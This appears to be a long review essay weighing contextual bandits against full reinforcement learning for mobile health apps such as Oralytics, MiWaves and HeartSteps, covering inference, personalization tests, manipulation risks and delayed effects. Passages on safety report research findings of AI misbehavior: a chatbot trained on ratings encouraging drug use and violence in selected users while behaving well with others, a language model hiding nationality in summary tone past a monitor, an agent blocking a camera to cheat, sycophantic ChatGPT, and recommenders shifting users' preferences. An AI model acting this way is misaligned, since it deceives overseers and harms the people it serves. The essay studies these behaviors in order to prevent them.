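In *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, Guo and Xu (2026) found similar failures in a single long run of decisions. They studied LinUCB, a popular bandit that picks the action with the highest plausible reward given the data. When its reward model was wrong, LinUCB could fail to settle on a policy. In their numerical examples, standard bandits sometimes oscillated or ended up with different policies in different runs.

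Guo and Xu's remedy weights each record by the inverse of the probability of the recorded action. It does not need a correct model of the reward and, unlike fixed limits, it allows some actions to become rarer over time. But the inverse probabilities still have to stabilize in a suitable sense, so the remedy does not work on data from every bandit. Guo and Xu also found that simpler policies stabilize more reliably, especially those that ignore context. This gives some support to choosing simple algorithms, but it also favors bandits without context over the contextual bandits that most trials use.

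Their proofs also assume that each new context is independent of earlier actions. That rules out delayed effects, which are likely when an app contacts the same person repeatedly. Zhang, Janson and Murphy's method allows such effects, but it needs many people and smooth probabilities.

In *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) construct a confidence interval for the average reward an algorithm would earn if deployed again, without assuming smoothness. Their method uses the trial's data to estimate how rewards vary under each action, reruns the algorithm many times in a simulator built from those estimates, and widens the interval to allow for errors in the simulator. It needs enough exploration to estimate each action's rewards, but it doesn't need importance weights or a policy that converges. So far it covers only bandits that ignore context,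 in settings where an action's rewards don't change over time. A simulator for Oralytics would also have to model people's habits and fatigue, which would require data on both.

Work on apps is a small part of this field. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026), a systematic review from November, counts 33 studies about clinical trials or dose-finding and only two about contextual bandits in mobile health.

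### Testing whether an algorithm personalized

After a trial, designers also want to know whether the algorithm learned anything real about individual people. Plots of its estimates can mislead them. The algorithm in the walking app HeartSteps decided five times a day whether to send each user a suggestion. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) plots the algorithm's estimate of a suggestion's benefit, divided by the estimate's uncertainty.

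They picked out two striking plots from the 91 users. For one user, the estimate rose above zero within days and stayed there, as if the algorithm had quickly learned that suggestions always helped. For the other, the estimate was mostly positive at times of day when the user's recent step counts had been steady, and mostly negative when they had varied a lot. Both patterns lasted for weeks, but that is weak evidence that they were real. Each day's estimate reuses the data behind the previous day's, so an early run of luck can keep the estimate on one side of zero for a long time.

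Ghosh and colleagues therefore designed a test that works by resampling, which here means simulating the trial again and again:

1. Choose a score for the pattern, such as the share of estimates above zero.
2. Use the trial's data to build a simulator in which the pattern has no real basis. For the first user, suggestions would have no benefit. For the second, their benefit would not depend on how much the step counts varied.
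3. Run the algorithm in the simulator many times and calculate the score each time.
4. Compare these scores with the score from the actual trial.

If the simulated trials often produce equally striking scores, the algorithm's random choices may explain the pattern. The team can apply the test to one user, or count the striking users in the whole trial and compare that number with the counts from the simulations. The count matters because a few of the 91 users are likely to look striking by luck.

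Trella and colleagues used this test on Oralytics, with 500 simulated trials for each of 16 states. The apparent lesson mentioned earlier, which was probably due to chance, concerned mornings when a person had averaged about 28 seconds of brushing over the past week, had received messages 45% of the time and had not opened the app the day before. The estimated benefit of a message in that state rose over the trial in what looked like steady learning, but it rose in almost the same way in simulated trials where messages had no benefit in that state. This may be because the algorithm used a single simple formula for all states, so a real benefit in the evening after poor brushing could have raised its estimate for similar mornings.

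With 16 states and the usual 5% significance level, about one state would pass the test by chance even if the algorithm had learned nothing. The test also can't check the Oralytics simulator's assumption that a message never makes brushing worse.

Personalizing may not improve the results even when an intervention's effect really differs between situations. Suppose a message adds 10 seconds in the evening and 4 in the morning. Sending it every time is still best. If the morning message instead took off 4 seconds, sending only in the evening would gain 2 seconds per session over always sending. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, test directly for this kind of gain. They compare the best personalized policy they can learn from a data set with the best single action for everyone, and they evaluate both on data they did not use for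 learning.

An analysis of a trial of a drug, psychotherapy or both for chronic depression found no significant benefit from personalizing treatment, in agreement with earlier analyses. A simpler test that splits the data in half once would have found a benefit in 8% of random splits. The test used in the analysis is for data with one decision per person, so it would need adapting for an app. But whether the algorithm does better than sending everyone the same thing is a question that applies to contextual bandits as much as to full reinforcement learning.

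### Analyzing a full learner's data

A full reinforcement learning algorithm could use the same safeguards as Oralytics and MiWaves. It would estimate the long-run benefit of a message instead of the immediate benefit, use a smooth curve to convert that estimate into a probability of sending the message, and keep that probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The three conditions set by Zhang, Janson and Murphy do not limit how far ahead the algorithm may plan.

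Meeting the conditions would take more care, because the Bellman equation takes the maximum over the next actions. When two actions are about equally good, a tiny change in the data can change which one has the higher estimate. The maximum also tends to select estimates that are too high by chance. If both actions are worth the same and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the higher estimate will be 2.3 seconds too high on average. Designers can avoid the switching by replacing the maximum with an average over the actions, weighted by the smooth probabilities with which the algorithm will choose them. They would still have to show, before the trial, that the resulting policy converges.

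The need for later analysis is therefore a strong reason to use smooth, randomized policies, but only a modest reason to use bandits. Investigators could probably draw valid conclusions more easily from a small full reinforcement learning algorithm with a smooth policy than from a bandit that nearly always takes the action that looks best. The bandit's remaining advantage is that it relies on immediate effects, which investigators can check with far less data than they would need to check a claim about the following week.

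## Whether short-sighted algorithms are safer for the people they act on

A bandit's reliance on immediate effects is also the basis for a safety argument, the fourth premise in the case for bandits. It has three steps:

1. An algorithm rewarded over a long horizon gains by moving people into states where reward is easy to obtain.
2. A one-step objective gives no credit for such a move, because the gain comes later.
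3. A bandit therefore has less reason to manipulate people.

Most of the evidence comes from recommender systems and chatbots, often with simulated users, so it applies to health apps only by analogy.

### An app that profits from dependence

The reward in MiWaves, the cannabis trial, was engagement. *reBandit* explains that unless participants stay engaged, investigators can't judge afterwards whether the messages worked. But engagement doesn't measure whether people use less cannabis, and the algorithm would get no reward from someone who quit the drug and then stopped opening the app.

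Suppose a similar app can offer either a coping exercise or a reassuring chat. The exercise earns 2 points of engagement tonight and doesn't affect later engagement. The chat earns 1.8 points tonight but makes the person rely on the app, which adds 0.1 points at every later decision. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later points are worth 0.9 in total, so full reinforcement learning values the chat at 2.7 and chooses it. A bandit counts only tonight's points and chooses the exercise. Full reinforcement learning prefers the chat at any discount factor above two thirds, which corresponds to an effective horizon of only three decisions.

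People do become attached to software this way. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots used for mental health, describes sessions of up to four hours and treats attachment as a predictable result of optimizing for warmth and continued engagement. MiWaves had far fewer ways to cause attachment because it could only send a short message or no message.

Planning over a long horizon is dangerous only when the reward and the person's interests diverge. The reward in Oralytics was brushing, and people brush most readily once they have a firm habit, which is what a dentist would want. Health interventions are often meant to change people, so an algorithm's incentive to change them can be an advantage.

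### Recommenders that change what people like

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared long-horizon and myopic recommenders on simulated users. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Their tastes then drifted toward those they expected the recommender to serve well. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were in either of two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there.

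The long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes away from where they started and into one narrow region. The myopic one moved them the same way, but less. The table shows the engagement each recommender earned, and what the same items would have earned if users had kept their initial tastes or had developed the tastes that random recommendations produce. The penalized versions included both hypothetical measures in their reward.

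| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first two rows support the safety argument. The long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one by recommending items that users would originally have found worthless. But the myopic recommender also shifted tastes considerably, even though it wasn't rewarded for doing so. The penalized long-horizon recommender stayed closest to both sets of reference tastes, so changing the objective protected users better than shortening the horizon.

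These results show what can happen but not how often. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which full reinforcement learning would act on its incentive. The penalty also worked when they trained the recommender on a user model learned from data, but learning that model took 7,500 simulated histories, far more than most health trials could supply. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) found a similar incentive in simulated political news. A standard full reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize users early so that its later recommendations would succeed more reliably.

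Feeds can change real people's views too. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on those already using it, partly because they kept following accounts they had found through it. This suggests that a health team might not be able to undo a harmful shift by turning its algorithm off, though the experiment didn't compare short-sighted algorithms with far-sighted ones.

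### Harm from a one-step reward

In the dependence example, the bandit avoided the reassuring chat only because the chat earned fewer points that night. If the chat had earned 2.2 points instead of 1.8, the bandit would have chosen it, and the person would still have come to rely on the app.

A short horizon can even create a harmful incentive that a longer one would remove. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now but erodes users' trust. A recommender with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A bandit can similarly choose messages that get a response now but wear people out over time.

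The paper also gives reason to worry about long horizons. It proves that, in a simple case with two possible sets of preferences, influencing a person is optimal over a sufficiently long horizon if the change permanently allows a higher average reward. It concludes that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

A one-step reward can also be harmful in itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on simulated users' ratings. In one setting, a user described a problem to a therapy chatbot, the chatbot replied once and the user rated the reply, which makes this a contextual bandit problem. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft in users who wanted to hear it.

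When only 2% of the users rewarded such replies, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Bandits are given context so they can personalize, and here personalization made the harm harder to detect. Other language models simulated the users, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful advice.

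OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. In April 2025 it updated ChatGPT after training that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated chatbot tried to please users by validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. It thought the new reward had probably contributed, along with other changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is the opposite of what the safety argument recommends.

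*Position* (2026) argues that this problem is general, because ratings collected within a single session favor agreement and validation even when these make longer-term outcomes worse. In a health app, then, an immediate reward limits harm only if the response it measures is itself good for the person, which is almost certainly true of more brushing tonight but may not be true of more time in an app.

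### How selection can bring the incentive back

Setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a simple game in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more now but lowers the next decision's reward by a full point. A short-sighted algorithm should therefore always defect. If it cooperates, later rewards are affecting its choices, which its designers meant to prevent.

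Ordinary myopic learners almost always defected. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still had a discount factor of 0, but those that happened to cooperate scored higher and were copied more often. Cooperation became more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

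In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made recommendations more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The team tried rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

Health teams use a mild form of selection. Oralytics' designers compared candidate algorithms by average brushing over whole simulated trials, and a team that runs several trials will tend to keep the version that did best. If it judged versions by total engagement, it could select one that made people dependent, even if every version was a bandit. The pressure toward dependence is much weaker when people choose among a few candidates, and a team can reduce it further by judging versions on health outcomes. But human judgment can also fail. OpenAI launched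 its update because users in a small test liked it, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

Krueger and colleagues found another failure that occurred without selection. A simple learner with a discount factor of 0 cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It couldn't observe its previous action, so it attributed rewards from earlier cooperation to its current cooperation.

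Suppose the learner spends half its time mostly cooperating and half mostly defecting, and takes its preferred action 95% of the time. Its average reward is then about −0.10 when it cooperates and −0.41 when it defects, even though defecting always gives an immediate reward half a point higher. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that cooperating gives the higher immediate reward. The MiWaves algorithm should avoid this error because its model compares each action with the probability the algorithm had of taking it, which recovers the true half-point difference in this example.

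### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA) as a way to keep the safety of a short horizon without giving up all foresight. The algorithm maximizes only the reward for its next step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. It therefore has no incentive to learn a long plan whose value the overseer can't see.

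In one test, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the rewriting step credit for the later decision, so the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

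The method can't prevent harm that takes only one step, such as flattering a user. It also fails if the approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a simulation of the decision that would follow, the model went back to hiding nationality. A health app could use a clinician's advance judgment that a message encourages independence as approval, but not a bonus calculated from users' later engagement, because that would reward dependence again.

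Good approval may be hard to automate. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined a grid game in which an algorithm can cheat by blocking a camera to score twice. In the original data, the algorithm cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA with perfect approval. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a model learned from examples, the best version still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so the low figure may reflect too little training rather than a lasting drawback of the method.

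Other proposals restrict how an algorithm may influence people, however far ahead it plans. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) trains an algorithm not to use "delicate" states, such as a person's preferences, as a means to its reward. In its simplest example, an agent could take a shortcut by pushing someone off a path into a river. An agent trained this way takes the long route while the person is there, but still uses the shortcut when the path is clear.

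*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences compared with a baseline. The proposal is conceptual, and a health team would have to decide which shifts to exempt, since some, such as wanting less cannabis, may be the purpose of the app.

### Safe actions

An algorithm can also do harm while it is still learning, and learning from the first injury would be too late to prevent it. In Oralytics and MiWaves, each action always had at least a 20% chance of being chosen. If a message were dangerous in a situation that arose ten times, such an algorithm would have at least an 89% chance of sending it at least once.

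A randomizing algorithm is acceptable only if each action is acceptable in every situation where the algorithm might choose it. Designers have to rule out unsafe actions beforehand, for example by blocking notifications while someone is driving. This rule applies equally to bandits and full reinforcement learning. It is easy to follow when the choice is between sending a message and staying silent, but a system that chose drug doses would need a separate list of permitted doses for each kind of patient. A short horizon would not make up for an error in that list.

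Individually acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable sequence. An app that makes two decisions a day and sends a message with 80% probability each time has a 4.4% chance of sending all 14 possible messages in a week. Over ten weeks, the chance of at least one such week is about 36%. If the designers think 14 messages are too many, they need a weekly cap. The same cap would stop both full reinforcement learning, which might send that many because it predicts a later benefit, and a bandit, which might do so because its objective leaves out later harm.

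### What clinicians can inspect

Another argument for the safety of bandits is that clinicians can check a linear reward model more easily than the value function of full reinforcement learning, which estimates total long-run reward. *reBandit* lists explainability among its requirements so that behavioral scientists and medical professionals can criticize the algorithm. It argues that linear models are "often considered interpretable" because they show the role of each factor simply. This is plausible, but a test of whether clinicians find more errors in one kind of model than in the other would be stronger evidence.

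Suppose a linear model estimates that a message adds 0.1 points of engagement, plus 0.2 in the evening, minus 0.15 if the person has recently used cannabis. A clinician can read these numbers and might object that people need the most support just after using. A value function might estimate the same message's benefit at 1.4 points. That figure combines the immediate response with forecasts of the person's later states and the algorithm's later choices, so a clinician would have trouble judging whether it was reasonable.

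But whether a model is linear is a separate choice from how far ahead the algorithm plans. A bandit can use an opaque neural network, and full reinforcement learning can use a linear value function. Even the MiWaves model is less simple than the example, because it has separate weights for each participant. Its state is three yes-or-no facts, so a team could instead show clinicians a table of a participant's sending probabilities in all eight situations. The team could make the same kind of table for a small full reinforcement learning algorithm.

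The bandit's model also omits information a clinician would need to spot delayed harm. It might show that reassuring chats raise engagement tonight, but it doesn't estimate whether they make people dependent. An explicit model of how people's states change could show that a chat raises the chance of someone relying on the app tomorrow from 20% to 30%. A clinician could then object to the chat before the app offered it to anyone.

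## What is lost when delayed effects are ignored

Simple examples show when ignoring delayed effects costs a bandit a lot, and a few trials have measured such effects in real people.

### Kinds of delayed effect

People can habituate to repeated messages, responding to them less over time, even when the messages are not a burden. For example, someone may stop noticing a notification that always looks the same. A few days without messages may relieve burden, but varying the messages may be more effective against habituation.

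*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) models burden as a loss that occurs when one message directly follows another. Suppose each message adds 10 points to a final health score, but every pair of consecutive messages subtracts 6. If the app sends each message with probability p, one more message adds 10 − 12p points on average, because it can form a pair with the message before it and another with the message after it. That is 6.4 points if the app sends 30% of the time, but −0.8 at 90%. Messages that look helpful in a trial that sends few of them can therefore do harm in an app that sends many.

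When a person drops out, all later rewards are lost. Suppose a message adds 5 seconds of brushing tonight, and the remaining messages would add 500 seconds over the rest of the course. If tonight's message makes the person 1 percentage point more likely to delete the app, the expected loss is 5 seconds, which cancels the gain. A bandit can't learn this from its rewards, because people who leave don't generate any more. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* warns that a missing response can reflect disengagement, so an algorithm that skips missing records may discard evidence that the intervention is a burden.

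Delayed effects can also be good. A suggested walk can become a habit, and a lesson on handling cravings can help for months. A bandit undervalues such actions, so it may choose them too rarely.

### A message that tires people

Suppose a person is either rested or tired, and the app can tell which.

| Person now | App's choice | Reward | Person next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Send a message | 10 | Tired |
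| Rested | Stay silent | 0 | Rested |
| Tired | Send a message | 1 | Tired |
| Tired | Stay silent | 0 | Rested |

A message earns 10 when the person is rested and 1 when she is tired, and silence earns 0, so a bandit always sends a message. It earns 10 once and then 1 at every later decision, for a long-run average of 1. Alternating between a message and silence earns an average of 5. Over 140 decisions, the length of an Oralytics course, the totals would be 149 and 700. More data would not help the bandit, because its estimates of the immediate rewards are already perfect.

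Even an app that sends at random half of the time, whatever the person's state, would do better. It averages 2.75 because she can recover when it doesn't send. The limits on randomization in Oralytics and MiWaves would help for the same reason. A bandit that can send at most 80% of the time averages 2.24 here.

To see how much foresight the better policy takes, start with a tired person and compare two plans for the next two decisions. Sending twice is worth 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. Staying silent and then sending is worth 10γ. Both plans leave the person tired, so whatever comes afterwards is worth the same. Resting her is therefore better when

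10γ > 1 + γ, which means γ > 1/9

At a discount factor of 1/9, the effective horizon is only 1.125 decisions, so a full reinforcement learning algorithm barely has to account for effects beyond the next decision.

A bandit loses most when fatigue is severe but passes quickly. If a message to a tired person earned 4 instead of 1, resting her would be better only at a discount factor above two thirds. If it earned 5 or more, resting her would never be better. If it still earned 1 but she needed seven silent decisions in a row to recover, the best cycle would average only 1.25 per decision, and resting her would be better only with a discount factor above about 0.94 or a horizon of about 17 decisions.

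### A lesson that pays off later

Now suppose the app can offer a lesson that lowers today's reward by 1 point, because it takes up the person's time, and adds 0.2 points to each of the next 20 rewards. The total gain is 20 × 0.2 − 1 = 3 points. A bandit counts only the −1, so it never offers the lesson unless its designers force it to explore.

Choosing the lesson requires looking further ahead than choosing the rest did, because the lesson's benefit comes in small amounts over several decisions. A full reinforcement learning algorithm would offer it only with a discount factor above about 0.84, or a horizon of about six decisions. If five or fewer decisions remain in the course, the lesson's benefit can't exceed the loss from offering it.

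### Seeing fatigue and avoiding it

Oralytics' count of recent messages and *reBandit*'s measure of recent engagement let a bandit react to fatigue, but they don't lead it to avoid causing fatigue. Even in the two-state example, where the context is as good as it could be, the bandit keeps the person tired.

If a message to a tired person earned −1, a bandit that can see fatigue would stay silent until she recovered. It would then alternate between messaging and silence, as the best policy does. When recovery takes one decision, such a bandit does worse than the best policy only if a message to a tired person does some good, but less than half as much as a message to a rested one.

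Oralytics could easily have been in that range. If its designers were right that a message can't reduce the next brushing, context alone could never make it better to send no message, however tired of messages a person became. The designers therefore also subtracted a penalty from the reward.

### Fading that messages may not have caused

The best-studied evidence on fading comes from the first HeartSteps trial, a *micro-randomized trial*, in which the app randomizes each person again at every decision point. The data cover 37 sedentary adults over six weeks, with five decision points a day. At each one, the app sent an activity suggestion with 60% probability if the person was eligible. People were not eligible while driving or already walking.

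According to *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024), a walking suggestion at the start of the trial roughly doubled the steps taken in the next half hour. The gain averaged about 22% over the whole trial, and on the fitted trend it would have disappeared after about four weeks.

The same paper reports that suggestions to break up sitting started with a larger effect than walking suggestions, but that their effect faded faster, possibly because of habituation. This pattern appears only in the minute-by-minute step counts. In the half-hour totals, suggestions to break up sitting started with a smaller effect than walking suggestions, and neither that effect nor its decline was statistically significant.

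Responses fade in other programs too. The effect of PEARL's nudges shrank over time. In *Development, implementation and evaluation of a smartphone application*, the rate at which office workers in India responded to prompts to interrupt their sitting fell from 77% in the first month to 31% in the sixth.

The messages may not have caused such declines. Novelty wears off, the weather changes and people get busy. Suppose a suggestion adds 100 steps on day 1 and only 20 on day 30. A trial could test whether the earlier messages caused the drop by withholding all suggestions from some people until day 30. If their first suggestion then added 100 steps, the earlier messages would explain all of the decline in the other group. If it added only 20, they would explain none of it. In that case, a bandit would lose nothing by ignoring the effect of its own earlier messages, though it would still have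 to adapt to the decline.

HeartSteps had no such comparison group. Everyone received suggestions at about the same rate, so the number of past suggestions rose with time in the study. The number of recent suggestions varied only slightly by chance. With 80% of decision points eligible, a person would receive about 17 suggestions in a typical week, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. Comparing weeks of 14 suggestions with weeks of 19 is little help in predicting what would happen if the app sent half as many as usual.

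Researchers still often infer fatigue when an intervention's effect fades. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a trial protocol, treats a change in the reminders' effectiveness over time as a sign of possible habituation or fatigue. But participants receive one of three reminders at every scheduled mealtime, so the trial has no meals without reminders for comparison.

*Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, 2026) analyzed six months of data from 108 heart patients, who had a 25% chance of receiving a text at each of four times a day. In the first 30 days, a text increased steps over the next hour by 17% for people with a Fitbit and by 10% for people with an Apple Watch, though the Apple Watch result could be due to chance. After that, the results differed between the devices. The patients were also progressing through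 a cardiac rehabilitation program, so any later change in their response may not have come from the texts.

In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) came closer to isolating the effect of the messages themselves. They summarized each person's recent messages as a "dosage" that rises by 1 with every message and shrinks by 5% at each decision, so a message loses half its weight in under three days. In data from the first HeartSteps trial, a higher dosage appeared to go with smaller immediate effects and lower later rewards.

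This is some evidence of burden, but it has two weaknesses. The team tried several rates of shrinkage before choosing one, which makes a chance finding more likely. Dosage also climbs from zero over about the first two weeks, when any novelty would be wearing off, so the effects of burden and fading novelty are hard to separate.

Liao and colleagues then simulated users based on these data and tried discount factors from 0 to 0.95. A discount factor of 0.9 gave the highest total reward in all three splits of the data, so planning ahead helped in the simulation. Their algorithm, which penalized each suggestion for its estimated effect on later rewards, beat an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of 37 simulated users. The average gain was equal to about 7% more steps after each decision.

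Part of that gain may have come from the better-performing algorithm's greater protection against errors in the baseline model. The simulated fatigue came from the same uncertain estimates, so the 7% gain can't confirm that real people tire this way.

### Notifications and dropout in Drink Less

A trial of Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, included people who received no notifications. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) analyzed data from 566 users. Each evening, the app had a 60% chance of sending a notification to each of 349 users. Another 120 were assigned a notification every day, and 97 were assigned none. Bell and colleagues counted people as disengaged from the first day of any week in which they never opened the app.

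| | Daily notification | Random evenings | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days until disengagement | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Disengaged by day 23 | 69% | 66% | 73% |

Most people stopped using the app whether or not it contacted them. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to show whether daily notifications reduce dropout, because the results are compatible with notifications lowering it by 16 percentage points or raising it by 8. The measure of dropout is also biased in favor of notifications, since opening the app once in response to a notification restarts the seven-day count, even if the person found the notification irritating.

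The nightly randomization also allows a direct test of short-term habituation, because chance decided who had received a notification the evening before. On average, a notification made people 3.5 times as likely to open the app within an hour. This multiple was 5% lower if they had also received one the previous evening, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% lower to 37% higher.

Even at the bottom of that range, a notification sent the evening after another would produce slightly more than half as many extra openings as one sent after a silent evening. By the rule from the two-state example, a bandit would be right to send every evening. But this test leaves out dropout and any fatigue that takes more than a day to build up.

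Bell and colleagues also found little sign that the multiple faded over the month. It fell by an estimated 0.7% a day, which could be due to chance. When planning the trial, they had assumed a fall of about 9% a day, which is far outside the confidence interval.

The data suggest that some of the immediate increase in use replaced later use. A notification raised the chance of opening the app within an hour from 3.6% to about 12.7%, a gain of 9 percentage points. Over 24 hours, the chance rose from 28% to about 34.7%, a gain of less than 7 points. If these figures are right, about a quarter of the extra openings in the first hour would have happened later that day without the notification. A bandit rewarded for openings within an hour would count all the extra openings in that hour as gains.

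In surveys reported in *It felt more real* (2025), 102 MiWaves participants said that checking in twice a day was doable, but participants rated typing a reply or exploring a link as more burdensome than reading a message. An algorithm that measures burden only by counting messages would miss this difference.

Whether people like prompts is also a poor guide to whether the prompts keep them engaged. *Role of Tailored Timing and Frequency Prompts* describes a trial of an online stress program with 87 health care workers. Of the 40 participants who gave their opinion of prompts tailored in timing and frequency, 39 appreciated them, but these prompts did not increase use of the program.

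### Benefits that arrive weeks later

Qian used the first HeartSteps trial to estimate a longer-term excursion effect, namely how one suggestion during the first five weeks changed a person's daily steps in week 6. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) estimates how much of this effect occurs because the suggestion gets the person walking in the next half hour.

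| Effect of one suggestion on daily steps in week 6 | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect, average over five weeks | +69 | −107 to 245 |
| Total effect, first decision point | +344 | −74 to 761 |
| Through immediate walking, average over five weeks | +25 | −3 to 53 |
| Through immediate walking, first decision point | +73 | 26 to 120 |

Only the last estimate is clearly above zero. The 344 steps are hard to believe, because one notification would have to add about 2,400 steps to a week that begins five weeks later. The 73 steps are more plausible, but they depend on an assumption that the trial's design can't guarantee, because the app randomized only the suggestions and not the walking that followed. Someone in good health may walk more both after a suggestion and in week 6, which would make the early walking look like the cause of the later walking.

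In both analyses, suggestions helped most early in the trial. Qian gives two possible reasons why later ones did less. People may have formed a habit and no longer needed prompting, or they may have grown tired of the messages. The first would mean the app had succeeded, but a bandit would receive the same weak response in either case.

If the early benefit is real, a bandit undervalues suggestions in the first week or two. The error might not change many of its decisions, because the immediate effect was also largest then and already favored sending. The benefit is also consistent with the dosage finding, since a suggestion could dull a person's response for a few days and still strengthen a habit over several weeks. But both findings come from the same 37 people, so they are not independent evidence.

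Habits also form differently from person to person. *HabitWalk* (Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the strength of 24 people's walking habits every day for 105 days and found that how that strength changed over time varied greatly between them. A single estimate of the delayed benefit would therefore be inaccurate for some people.

Qian notes that researchers usually infer long-term effects from behavioral theory instead of estimating them. *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (2016) discussed both immediate and later effects, but analysts of these trials still often measure only the immediate effect, even for messages that teach skills.

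Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, studied 373 adults in a 60-day program of texts based on cognitive and dialectical behavioral therapy. None of the six kinds of text raised people's mood three hours later by more than 0.06 points on a nine-point scale, and even those differences could be due to chance. One of the texts advised people to take longer breaks from their devices over the next five days, so most of any benefit would have come after the measurement. Because each person received a randomly chosen text each day, researchers could also use the same data to estimate whether Monday's text affected Thursday's mood.

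## Building delayed effects into a bandit's reward

Designers can keep a bandit and still make it account for the future by changing the reward it learns from. The Bellman equation shows how large the change has to be. When the choice is between a message and silence, sending is better only if

immediate gain from sending > γ × (future value after silence − future value after sending)

where γ is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the future value that the message uses up, and an ordinary bandit treats it as zero. If designers subtract the correct amount from the reward each time the app sends a message, the bandit will make the same decisions as full reinforcement learning, because the designers have already done the planning. The hard part is finding the correct amount.

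### The right charge for a message

In the example of the person who is either rested or tired, a message earns 10 or 1 and leaves her tired, while silence earns nothing and leaves her rested. Under the best policy, which sends only when she is rested, the values of the two states are

V(rested) = 10 + γ × V(tired)

V(tired) = γ × V(rested)

Subtracting V(tired) from V(rested) gives 10/(1 + γ). A message leaves her tired instead of rested at the next decision, so the exact charge is that difference discounted once, or 10γ/(1 + γ). This is about 4.7 when γ is 0.9 and approaches 5 as γ approaches 1. After subtracting 4.7, a message is worth 5.3 when she is rested and −3.7 when she is tired, so the bandit correctly alternates between messages and silence.

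The designers don't need to be this accurate, because any charge between 1 and 10 produces the same behavior. A charge below 1 changes nothing, and one above 10 silences the app. This tolerance for rough guesses is the best argument for the method.

The range of suitable charges narrows when users differ. Suppose a second user gains 3 from a message when rested and 0.3 when tired. With a charge of 4.7, she would never get a message. A single charge that suits both users has to lie between 1 and 3. If she gained only 0.9 when rested, no single charge would suit both.

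### A charge recalculated every night

HeartSteps V2 was a 90-day trial for people with blood pressure in the stage 1 hypertension range. Five times a day, an algorithm decided whether to suggest a walk. Its reward was the logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes, so a gain of 0.1 means about 10% more steps. Liao and colleagues gave each participant a separate algorithm and based the penalty for delayed effects on the person's dosage, a measure of recent messages that rises by 1 with each message and shrinks by 5% at each decision. Dosage also counted separate suggestions to break up sitting, since these can be a burden too. Someone who received a suggestion at every decision would approach a dosage of 20.

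To turn dosage into a charge, the team used a deliberately simple Markov decision process with four assumptions:

- The person's circumstances, such as location and temperature, vary at random and don't depend on earlier suggestions.
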